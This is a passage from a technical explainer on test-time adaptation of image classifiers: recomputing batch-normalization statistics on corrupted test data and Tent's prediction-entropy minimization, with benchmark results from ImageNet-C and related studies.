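# Adapting classifiers at test time by recomputing normalization statistics and minimizing prediction entropy

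## Classifiers that must adapt to unlabeled test data

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model, or its outputs, during deployment, learning only from the unlabeled test inputs. For example, an image classifier attached to a roadside camera may have been trained on clear photographs and work well in clear weather. In fog, the same cars and signs look paler and flatter than anything in the training set, and the classifier makes more errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, misclassifies 23.9 percent of clean photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes. Averaged over fog and 14 other kinds of image damage, the same architecture misclassifies 60.8 percent, based on the accuracies in Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020),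 *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*.

Fog lasts, which helps a classifier adapt to it. Schneider and colleagues point out that a car in a sandstorm meets the same condition in frame after frame, and that dirt on a factory camera stays until somebody wipes it off. A deployed model therefore soon has many unlabeled examples of the new condition.

The data used to train a model are usually called *source* data, and the shifted data it meets afterwards are called *target* data. At test time the operator has the model and the target inputs, but not the source data or the target labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, call this setting fully test-time adaptation and give practical reasons for it. A developer may ship a model without its training data to save bandwidth, protect privacy or guard a commercial asset. Even when the source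 data are available, reprocessing them during deployment may take too much computation. Target labels take time to collect, and the model has to keep classifying in the meantime.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the two main kinds of shift correspond to a change in the first factor of each product. With $s$ for source and $t$ for target, *covariate shift* means

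$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

Fog is a typical example, since it changes the image of a bus but not the label. The definition is somewhat idealized here because a training set of clear photographs contains almost no foggy ones, so the source data hardly determine $p_s(y\mid x)$ for a foggy image.

*Label shift* means

$$p_s(y)\neq p_t(y),\qquad p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y).$$

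Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays of which 5 percent show the disease, then uses it during an outbreak in which 40 percent do. Within each class, the X-rays look the same as before. But the correct probability of pneumonia for a given X-ray changes, because by Bayes' rule $p_t(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p_s(y\mid x)\,p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. An ambiguous image with a 30 percent probability of pneumonia before the outbreak now has a probability of about 84 percent.

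Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, list further kinds, such as concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same and the labeling rule changes. They also report that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift. However, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that real shifts often combine the first two kinds. For example, fog makes cyclists look paler and probably also reduces the number of them on the road.

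### Neighboring settings

Several older techniques also fit a model to new data. They differ in what data they need and when learning happens. The table follows Wang and colleagues' comparison.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | When the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | in a further round of training |
| Domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | in training, on both sets together |
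| Test-time training | inputs and labels | inputs | in an altered original training, then again at test time |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | at test time only |

Fine-tuning won't work for the roadside camera because it needs labels, and the foggy photographs have none. The usual form of domain adaptation would require the developers to keep the clear photographs and train on them along with the foggy ones.

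Test-time training comes closest, but it requires changing how the model is originally trained. Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019). The network has a shared feature extractor with two heads, one for the real task and one for an auxiliary task that needs no human labels (in their case, predicting how far an image has been rotated). The original training minimizes the sum of both losses, and at test time only the auxiliary loss is used to update the shared extractor. This gives the model a learning signal designed for adaptation, but the method can't be applied as is to an ordinary downloaded classifier, which has no auxiliary head.

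Researchers draw the boundaries of test-time adaptation differently. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, include source-free domain adaptation, which makes many passes over a complete unlabeled target set before predicting anything. Xiao and Snoek treat it as a separate problem because it adds a stage between training and use. The rule against using source data is also not always strict. Niu and colleagues describe methods that keep no labeled source set but still use unlabeled source data, for instance to estimate its feature statistics. Someone who has downloaded a model may not have that data.

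### Class probabilities and entropy

Without labels, an adaptation method has to take its signal from the inputs or from the model's own predictions. A classifier with $C$ classes first computes a real-valued score $z_c$, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{z_k}}.$$

The Shannon entropy of these probabilities, or *prediction entropy*, measures how widely the model spreads its bets:

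$$H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c.$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. With three classes and natural logarithms, the prediction $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ has an entropy of about 0.11, while the uniform prediction has an entropy of about 1.10.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true label, so computing it requires the label. Prediction entropy uses only the predicted probabilities, so it can be computed at test time, but it can be low even when the prediction is wrong. If the true class is the second of the three, the prediction above is badly wrong and its entropy is still 0.11. Whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers is a separate property, called calibration.

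### What normalization layers store

A convolutional network turns each image into a stack of feature maps, one per channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. For a batch of images the result is an array with four axes: $N$ images, $C$ channels (here $C$ no longer counts classes), height $H$ and width $W$. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy proposed in *Batch Normalization* (2015), treats each channel $c$ separately. During training it computes

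$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}x_{nchw},\qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}(x_{nchw}-\mu_c)^2,$$

and then standardizes the channel and rescales it:

$$\hat{x}_{nchw}=\frac{x_{nchw}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y_{nchw}=\gamma_c\,\hat{x}_{nchw}+\beta_c.$$

Here $y$ is the layer's output, not a label, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ are learned parameters that let the network undo the standardization where that helps.

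The mean and variance in these formulas depend on every image in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image in deployment to depend on that image alone, so they averaged the batch statistics over the training data and fixed the result. Most software instead keeps a running average during training. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that these stored numbers are a kind of learned parameter that gradient descent neither uses nor updates.

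With fixed statistics, the layer is a linear function of its input, $y=ax+b$, where $a=\gamma_c/\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}$ and $b=\beta_c-a\mu_c$. Wu and He (2018) conclude in *Group Normalization* that no normalization happens at test time, since the layer only applies constants that would have normalized the source data. Suppose a channel had mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 on clear photographs, and fog changes these to 0.7 and 0.1. The standardized values now have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, but the later layers were trained with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

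Other normalization layers use the same formula and average over different axes.

| Layer | One mean and variance for each | Averaged over | Statistics at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | channel | $N$, $H$, $W$ | stored, from source data |
| Group normalization | image and group of channels | $H$, $W$ and the channels in the group | from the test image |
| Layer normalization, convolutional network | image | $C$, $H$, $W$ | from the test image |
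| Layer normalization, transformer | token | embedding dimension | from the test token |

The last row is about transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or tokens, each represented by a vector of numbers. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) gives the per-token formula. Group normalization becomes layer normalization when there is a single group, and instance normalization, a fourth variant, when there is one channel per group.

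Only batch normalization averages across images, so only it has to store a mean and variance for use at test time. The others compute their statistics from the current input. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) present it as an advantage that their layer does exactly the same computation in training and testing. A network with group or layer normalization therefore has no stale mean and variance to replace, though its scale and shift parameters are still fitted to source data. Batch normalization remained in use in image networks partly because it was more accurate there. With 32 images per processor, Wu and He measured an ImageNet error of 23.6 percent for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, 24.1 percent with group normalization and 25.3 percent with layer normalization.

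The two basic methods of test-time adaptation work on these layers. Statistics recomputation replaces the stored means and variances with those of the test data. Tent does the same and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent to lower prediction entropy.

### Online, offline and episodic protocols

Test inputs usually arrive in batches, and an experimenter has to decide how long to keep each update. In *online* adaptation, the model sees each batch once and carries its updates forward to the next. In *offline* adaptation, it can adapt on the whole test set, in one or more passes, before making its final predictions. *Episodic* adaptation restores the original model after every input or batch, so no update, good or bad, affects later predictions. The choice affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues report 44.0 percent error for Tent online and 42.3 percent offline on the same corrupted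 images.

Niu and colleagues distinguish how much data each update uses from how long its effect lasts, a distinction these names tend to obscure. A method can learn from one image at a time and never reset. In an intermediate approach common in benchmarks, the model adapts online within one type of corruption and returns to its source state before the next. Continual adaptation omits that reset too, so errors have far longer to build up.

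There is often confusion about whether a batch's predictions come from the model before or after the gradient step on that batch. Liang and colleagues define test-time adaptation as adapting before predicting, and Niu and colleagues describe online methods as producing predictions immediately after an update. By default, Tent instead predicts first and then takes the gradient step, so the new scale and shift parameters take effect only from the next batch. Wang and colleagues chose this order for efficiency, since predicting after the step would require a second forward pass. The batch's own means and variances influence its predictions under either order, because the network computes them during the forward pass.

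The order of updating and predicting matters most under episodic resets. A method that predicts before updating would discard every gradient step at the reset without using it. Episodic methods that rely on gradients therefore have to update before predicting, as the standard version of test-time training does.

### Corruption benchmarks and how to read their scores

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from artificially damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. There are 50,000 of those, so the full benchmark has 3.75 million. The types fall into four families:

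- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

An algorithm generates a different fog pattern for each image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruption types and five severity levels to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are datasets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions don't change labels or class frequencies, so in their standard form these benchmarks test covariate shift but not label shift.

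Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined the customary score. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

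and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, which papers usually multiply by 100. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a worse network can exceed that, as the compact network SqueezeNet does with 104.4.

mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's error, not an error rate, although papers print it with a percent sign. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its plain error on the same benchmark is the 60.8 percent given above. Its corruption error of 66 for fog means it makes about two thirds as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet does. Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions unequally. Reducing error by one percentage point lowers mCE more on an easy corruption, where AlexNet's total is small, than on a hard one.

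A network that makes fewer mistakes on all images will also make fewer on corrupted ones, so a falling mCE does not by itself show that networks cope better with corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error, and by that measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

Comparing results across papers also takes some care, because Schneider and colleagues use mCE as their main metric, whereas Wang and colleagues report plain error rates, averaged over all five severities on ImageNet-C but only at the highest severity on the CIFAR sets. Even two mCE values may not be exactly comparable, because, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes, research groups have used slightly different pipelines for the benchmark.

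Adapting on ImageNet-C may not be a fair use of the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it to test existing networks and asked researchers not to train on its images. Schneider and colleagues argue that the standard evaluation, which treats each image as if its corruption were new, understates how well a model could do when a corruption persists. They propose reporting unadapted scores alongside adapted ones, with either 8 or all 50,000 images available for adaptation. That seems reasonable for fog on a roadside camera, but for a single blurred photograph uploaded by a stranger, the relevant score is the unadapted one or one from a method that can work with a single image.

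## Recomputing batch-normalization statistics on test data

Statistics recomputation, the simpler of the two basic methods, needs no labels, loss function or gradient step, and it changes very little of the network. Schneider and colleagues count about 53,000 scale and shift parameters in ResNet-50. Each scale and shift pair has one mean and one variance, so recomputation replaces about 53,000 statistics and leaves all 25.6 million trained parameters unchanged.

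### AdaBN and the 2020 studies

The idea comes from domain adaptation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed it as adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesized that a network's weights store knowledge about labels, while its normalization statistics store the traits of a particular dataset.

They first checked whether the statistics differ between datasets. They gave an ImageNet-trained network batches of 64 images, each batch taken from either the Caltech-256 photo collection or Bing search results for the same classes. For each batch, they joined the means and variances of one layer into a single vector. A linear classifier could identify the batch's origin almost perfectly from that vector alone. The two collections formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers, so adapting only the output layer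 would not be enough.

AdaBN computes each channel's mean and variance over all the target images and normalizes with those. Its gains were uneven. On Office-31, a benchmark of 31 object classes photographed in three settings, average accuracy rose from 75.5 to 76.7 percent. A network trained on Caltech-256 and tested on Bing images barely improved (35.1 to 35.2 percent), which Li and colleagues attributed to the noise and variety of web images. The gains were much larger on satellite images. They trained a cloud detector on one satellite's images and applied it to two others, and AdaBN raised the overlap between predicted and true cloud regions from 39.0 to 64.5 percent on one and from 14.5 to 29.7 percent on the other. A new sensor probably alters all its images in much the same way, whereas Bing images differ from Caltech photographs in many ways.

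In 2020, two groups independently tested the idea on corruption benchmarks. Schneider and colleagues applied it to a wide range of existing networks. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the statistics separately for each batch, during the same forward pass that produces the predictions. They noted that large deployed systems already batch inputs to use hardware efficiently, which leaves a few milliseconds to examine each batch before the predictions are due.

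### The forward pass, layer by layer

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source data, and fog changes these to 2 and 0.5. One foggy image produces an activation of 1.5. With source statistics, the layer standardizes it to $(1.5-0)/1=+1.5$. With test statistics, it gets $(1.5-2)/0.5=-1$. The sign flips because 1.5 is above the mean for clear photographs but below the mean for foggy ones.

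The sign matters because the next operation is often a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. For simplicity, this example assumes a scale of 1, a shift of 0, and roughly normal activations. With source statistics, nearly every activation from foggy images stays positive, since zero lies four standard deviations below the mean. The channel is then active for nearly every image, whether or not its visual pattern is present. With test statistics, it is active about half the time, as it was in training.

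The same channel shows why the layers need correcting in order. Its average output after the ReLU is about 0.4 on source data. On foggy images, the average is about 2 with source statistics and about 0.4 with test statistics. Suppose a channel in the next layer copies this output. If we ran the foggy images through the unmodified network and recorded the mean at every layer, we would store a mean of 2 for the copy. But once the first layer uses test statistics, the copy's true mean is 0.4, so subtracting 2 would create a new error.

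A single forward pass avoids this problem. The first normalization layer standardizes its channels using the batch's mean and variance, and each later layer computes its statistics from values the earlier layers have already corrected. In PyTorch, this only requires switching the batch-normalization layers to training mode while the rest of the network stays in evaluation mode. Schneider and colleagues also advise shuffling the test images, because a batch with an unusual mix of classes biases the statistics.

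Exact statistics for 50,000 images are harder to compute because the images don't fit in memory as one batch. For their measurements, Schneider and colleagues split the network into stages with a few normalization layers each. If a stage has three such layers, they run all the images through it three times and update its statistics each time, so that the later layers' statistics reflect the changes to the earlier ones. The stage's outputs then become the inputs to the next stage.

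Each correction only shifts and rescales a channel, but Li and colleagues point out that the nonlinear functions between layers make the combined effect on the network's output highly nonlinear. Correcting one late layer is no substitute for correcting layers throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues used test statistics only in the last normalization layer of a small ResNet, with source statistics everywhere else, the network performed noticeably worse than the unmodified version.

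### The moment-shift premise

Recomputation rests on the premise that a shift mostly changes the means and variances (the first two moments) of a network's internal features. If so, standardizing source features by source statistics and target features by target statistics should give about the same distribution:

$$\frac{f(x_s)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\;\overset{d}{\approx}\;\frac{f(x_t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

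Here $f$ is the value of one feature, $x_s$ and $x_t$ are source and target inputs, and $\overset{d}{\approx}$ means "has approximately the same distribution as".

In one case the correction is exact. Suppose the shift turns every source activation $h$ into $ah+b$, with $a>0$. Then $\mu_t=a\mu_s+b$ and $\sigma_t=a\sigma_s$, so

$$\frac{(ah+b)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}=\frac{h-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

and the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the clean image. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, prove for a simple one-hidden-layer model that some error remains whenever the distortion is increasing but not of this form. Glare that pushes many different activations up to nearly the same high value would be an example.

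The premise also requires that $a$ and $b$ be the same for all images that share the statistics, and that the features the network relies on survive the shift. Schneider and colleagues note that a network might depend on features that corruption destroys. In that case, new statistics would not help, and the weights would have to change.

Finally, the new statistics are only estimates. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (Kimura, 2025) analyzes the expected squared error of the estimated mean. Leaving out small corrections, this error is $(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$ for the source mean, however much test data arrives, and $\sigma_t^2/m$ for the mean of $m$ independent test values. In the fog example, these are 4 and $0.25/m$, so even one test value gives a better estimate than the source mean. If fog had moved the mean by only 0.01, it would take more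 than 2,500 independent values to do better, and neighboring pixels are far from independent. Kimura concludes that it is best to replace the source mean entirely when the test sample is very large. The analysis covers how well the mean is estimated, not how accurately images are classified.

### Accuracy with ample test data

On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 percent by computing the statistics on all 50,000 images of each corruption at each severity. They also tested all 25 pretrained architectures in torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, computing the statistics on 2,000 images at a time. Every architecture improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

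The correction also helped networks that had already been trained to resist corruption. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of training on heavily altered images, from 53.6 to 45.4.

Nado and colleagues report an mCE of 60.28 for their own ResNet-50, lower than Schneider and colleagues' 62.2. More test data can't explain the difference, since Nado and colleagues used batches of only 100 images in their main ImageNet-C comparison. Differences in the trained network or the image processing seem more likely. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gain, from 39.2 to 48.7 percent accuracy, with 32 images per corruption and severity.

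The gains behind these averages vary widely between corruptions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested recomputation on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with a Wide ResNet and batches of 200. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points on average. The average gain was 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather. Mean accuracy rose from 86.9 to 90.4 percent at the lowest severity and from 56.5 to 79.6 percent at the highest.

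Recomputation lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions: the three mildest levels of brightness, the two mildest levels of fog, and the mildest level of both contrast and defocus blur. The unadapted network was already at least 90 percent accurate in these conditions, so there was little to correct, and noise in the estimated statistics probably lowered accuracy more than the correction raised it. An operator of the roadside camera might therefore get better accuracy in light mist by leaving the network unadapted.

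### How much the means and variances explain

Schneider and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that differences in means and variances mostly explain the loss of accuracy on corrupted images. Corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 percentage points, and recomputation restores 11.5 of them, a little under a third. Some of the remaining loss must be unavoidable, because blur and noise destroy information. But a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reaches 64.5 percent after recomputation, compared with 50.7 percent for the ordinary one. Since the architecture and test images are the same, much of the remaining loss must come from the ordinary network's learned weights.

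Their other evidence is a correlation between the size of the shift in the statistics and the error rate. They measured the shift by a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the cost of moving one distribution onto another. Treating each channel as normal and dividing by the source variance, the squared distance is

$$\widetilde W^2=\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

For the foggy channel above, the distance is $4+0.25=4.25$. Within each family of corruptions, the distance averaged over the network's layers rose almost linearly with error. Schneider and colleagues fitted a line to the five severities of one corruption per family and used it to predict the errors on the others. The predictions were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for noise, 7 for digital corruptions and 11 for blur and weather.

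This could be useful for estimating a deployed model's error without labels, but it is weaker evidence for the premise than it may appear. The distance between the source and target statistics also predicts the adapted network's errors, and does so more accurately (off by 4 to 8 points), even though adaptation has already replaced the source statistics. A severe corruption presumably shifts the means and variances and also does other damage, so the distance would correlate with the error rate even if the shift caused only part of the error.

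For more direct evidence, Nado and colleagues plotted the outputs of normalization layers in a small ResNet for clean training images and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With source statistics, many corrupted activations fell outside the range of the training activations. With test statistics, the two distributions largely overlapped. The match was incomplete because normalization treats each channel separately. The covariances between channels in the penultimate layer moved closer to those of the training data but still differed.

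Matching the overall distributions of features could still leave the features of individual images uncorrected, so Benz and colleagues compared a network's features for clean images with its features for noisy ones. Recomputing the statistics made the two sets of features more alike at all five severities of Gaussian noise. They also found that the statistics hardly changed between batches of different clean photographs but changed clearly when they added noise. They interpret the means and variances as describing an image's style rather than its content.

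Mehrbod and colleagues tested whether matching more than the mean and variance helps. Their method, adaptive quantile recalibration, records 101 percentiles of each channel on 10,000 training images. At test time, it maps each percentile of the test batch onto the corresponding source percentile and interpolates between them, so it can correct changes in the shape of a channel's distribution as well as shifts and rescalings. For a ResNet-50 with batch normalization at the middle severity of ImageNet-C, accuracy was 41.6 percent without adaptation, 53.1 with recomputed means and variances and 54.4 with percentiles. Means and variances therefore provide most of the gain available from this kind of channel-by-channel matching. On defocus blur, the extra flexibility reduced accuracy from 37.2 to 35.1 percent.

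### Where recomputation fails

Recomputation can lower accuracy when the statistics have not shifted. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set whose makers tried to reproduce the way ImageNet was collected. Classifiers do worse on it, but its photographs have no common distortion, so the source statistics still fit and recomputation only replaces them with noisier estimates. Nado and colleagues found that recomputation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0 to 58.3 percent. Schneider and colleagues found that the drop disappears as batches grow, as expected if estimation noise causes it.

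Recomputing the statistics does little on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Schneider and colleagues still measured an error above 99 percent, and Nado and colleagues raised the accuracy of a different network, DenseNet-121, only from 1.80 to 1.87 percent. Schneider and colleagues first suggest that this shift is more severe than those in ImageNet-C, but later attribute the problem mainly to the features the network has learned to use. The second explanation fits the premise better. If a network relies on a grassy background to recognize an animal, standardizing its response to grass won't help it recognize that animal indoors.

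**Mixed corruptions.** When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, recomputation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. A single mean and variance can't bring differently corrupted groups of images to the distribution the later layers were trained on. Suppose half of a batch is foggy, with a channel mean of 2, and the other half is dark, with a mean of −2, and both halves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled standard deviation is about 2.06, so standardization puts the foggy images around +0.97 and the dark ones around −0.97, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 within each group.

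Nado and colleagues got a more favorable result. With up to 19 corruption types at once and batches of 500, recomputation became less effective but still beat the source statistics on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. However, they mainly compared calibration there, which can improve without much gain in accuracy. In another experiment, they computed the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, and performance fell only marginally. So the statistics can come from images other than the ones being classified, as long as the corruption is the same.

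*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) uses test batches that combine images from several domains. It warns that normalizing with statistics from such batches can be counterproductive, and its main protocol forbids this for every method.

Recomputing the statistics can have little effect or do harm when a network was pretrained on a very large dataset. Schneider and colleagues tested this with ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet. Recomputation reduced the mean corruption error (mCE) of a version trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and that of a larger pretrained version rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that recomputation harmed a network trained with 300 million additional images.

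Schneider and colleagues suggest that with so much data, a network learns features whose means and variances are about the same for clean and corrupted images, so there is nothing to correct. Nado and colleagues focus on the stored statistics. A collection of hundreds of millions of images probably includes many that are blurred, dark or noisy, so the stored statistics already reflect these conditions and are based on far more data than any test batch. Neither group tested its explanation directly, and both could be true. In either case, recomputing would do harm by replacing good statistics with worse estimates, as on ImageNetV2.

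### Comparison with group normalization

Group normalization computes its statistics from each image separately, so it might seem to provide the same correction without needing a batch. Schneider and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet with it and measured their mCE on ImageNet-C:

| Network | Group normalization | Batch normalization, source statistics | Batch normalization, test statistics |
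|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

The group-normalization networks did better than unadapted batch normalization but clearly worse than adapted batch normalization. Networks trained without normalization layers, using an initialization called Fixup, gave similar results. Schneider and colleagues infer that corruption also shifts the internal features of these networks, but that the effect is spread through the parameters, where it is harder to fix. In a batch-normalization network, the effect shows up in a few stored numbers that are easy to replace.

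The advantage of recomputed statistics depends on the test images sharing a shift. On the shuffled version of ImageNet-C, the group-normalization ResNet-50 had an error of 57.3 percent, against 60.9 percent for adapted batch normalization. The difference was larger on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. There, group normalization had an error of 70.8 percent and adapted batch normalization 76.0 percent. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, adapted batch normalization had a slightly lower error than group normalization, 59.9 percent against 61.2 percent.

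Newer measurements partly reverse the ranking on ImageNet-C. In Mehrbod and colleagues' experiments at middle severity, an unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalization was 55.7 percent accurate, compared with 53.1 percent for one with batch normalization and recomputed statistics. Group normalization's lead came largely from the noise corruptions. Its accuracy was 54.5 percent with Gaussian noise, compared with 45.5 percent for batch normalization, but in fog it was 55.8 percent, compared with 62.2 percent.

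The normalization layer may not be the reason for the reversal. Mehrbod and colleagues took their ImageNet networks from public libraries, where training recipes vary, while Schneider and colleagues trained their own group-normalization networks with a standard recipe. The newer group-normalization network was also about 6 points more accurate than the unadapted batch-normalization one on images with altered brightness, a corruption that barely affects either, which suggests that it is a generally better classifier. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still found the older ranking, although with a slightly different group-normalization ResNet. That network had an error of 72.8 percent on ImageNet-C without adaptation, while Tent reduced the error of a batch-normalization ResNet-50 from 82.0 to 63.6 percent with batches of 16. Tent also adjusts the scale and shift parameters, so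 not all of that gain comes from recomputing the statistics.

### Current architectures and pretrained models

For networks that use batch normalization, recomputation remains the main source of improvement in recent experiments. Guha Majumdar and Saha report an average gain of 12.2 points from recomputing statistics alone, and 13.3 from the full Tent method. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examines more elaborate methods, in which a teacher copy of the network supplies training targets for a student copy. There too, adapting the teacher's statistics gave better overall results than keeping the source statistics.

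Recomputation in its original form doesn't apply to vision transformers, which use layer normalization, but their internal features still shift. Mehrbod and colleagues applied their percentile matching to a transformer trained on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C at middle severity from 49.7 to 52.7 percent. For a transformer pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 63.8 percent. In this case, more pretraining data made the network more robust but didn't remove the shift that channel-by-channel matching can correct.

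That result doesn't contradict the findings on networks pretrained on billions of images, since ImageNet-21K is far smaller and percentile matching is a different correction. Unlike recomputation, percentile matching requires running source images through the trained network and storing the percentiles before deployment, which someone who has only downloaded the weights may be unable to do.

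## Minimizing prediction entropy over scale and shift parameters

Recomputing the statistics leaves each layer's scale and shift, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, at their trained values. Tent also adjusts these to lower the entropy of predictions on the test data, which makes the predictions more confident. By 2020, researchers had often added an entropy term to a supervised loss during training, but Wang and colleagues describe Tent as the first method to minimize entropy during testing with no other loss and no other data. The model only has to be a trained, differentiable classifier that outputs probabilities.

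### Tent step by step

Before the first batch, Tent discards the source means and variances and freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch of $N$ images through the network, with each normalization layer using the batch's own means and variances.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the mean prediction entropy of the batch, $L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i)$.
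4. Backpropagate $L$ and take one gradient-descent step with learning rate $\eta$, so that $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\partial L/\partial\gamma$ and $\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\partial L/\partial\beta$.
5. Keep the new scales and shifts, and go on to the next batch.

(Wang and colleagues' diagram of the method has a plus sign in these updates. Taken literally, that would increase the entropy.)

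On the roadside camera, the means and variances would come only from the latest batch of frames, while the scales and shifts would reflect every batch since adaptation began.

Scales and shifts make up less than 1 percent of a typical network's parameters, and about 0.2 percent of ResNet-50's. Wang and colleagues update only these parameters for stability and efficiency, since they are few and each acts linearly on a single channel. Changing all the trained weights would risk losing what the model learned, because at test time they are the only remaining record of the source data. The first normalization layer is close to the input, so the backward pass still has to go through nearly the whole network, and the restriction saves less computation than one might expect from the small number of parameters.

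Wang and colleagues started from the optimizer settings used to train each network. They reduced the batch size to save memory and lowered the learning rate by the same factor. On ImageNet, this gave batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. On the smaller datasets, they used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001.

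### The entropy gradient

To see what one step does, consider a single image and suppose for the moment that its logits can move freely. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial p_j/\partial z_k=p_j(\delta_{jk}-p_k)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a probability is $\partial H/\partial p_j=-(\log p_j+1)$. The chain rule combines them:

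$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-\sum_j(\log p_j+1)\,p_j(\delta_{jk}-p_k)=-p_k(\log p_k+1)+p_k\sum_j p_j(\log p_j+1).$$

The last sum equals $1-H$, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k(\log p_k+H).$$

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is about 0.898, and the gradients are as follows:

| $p_k$ | $\log p_k$ | $\log p_k+H$ | Gradient |
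|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.511 | +0.387 | −0.232 |
| 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.306 | +0.092 |
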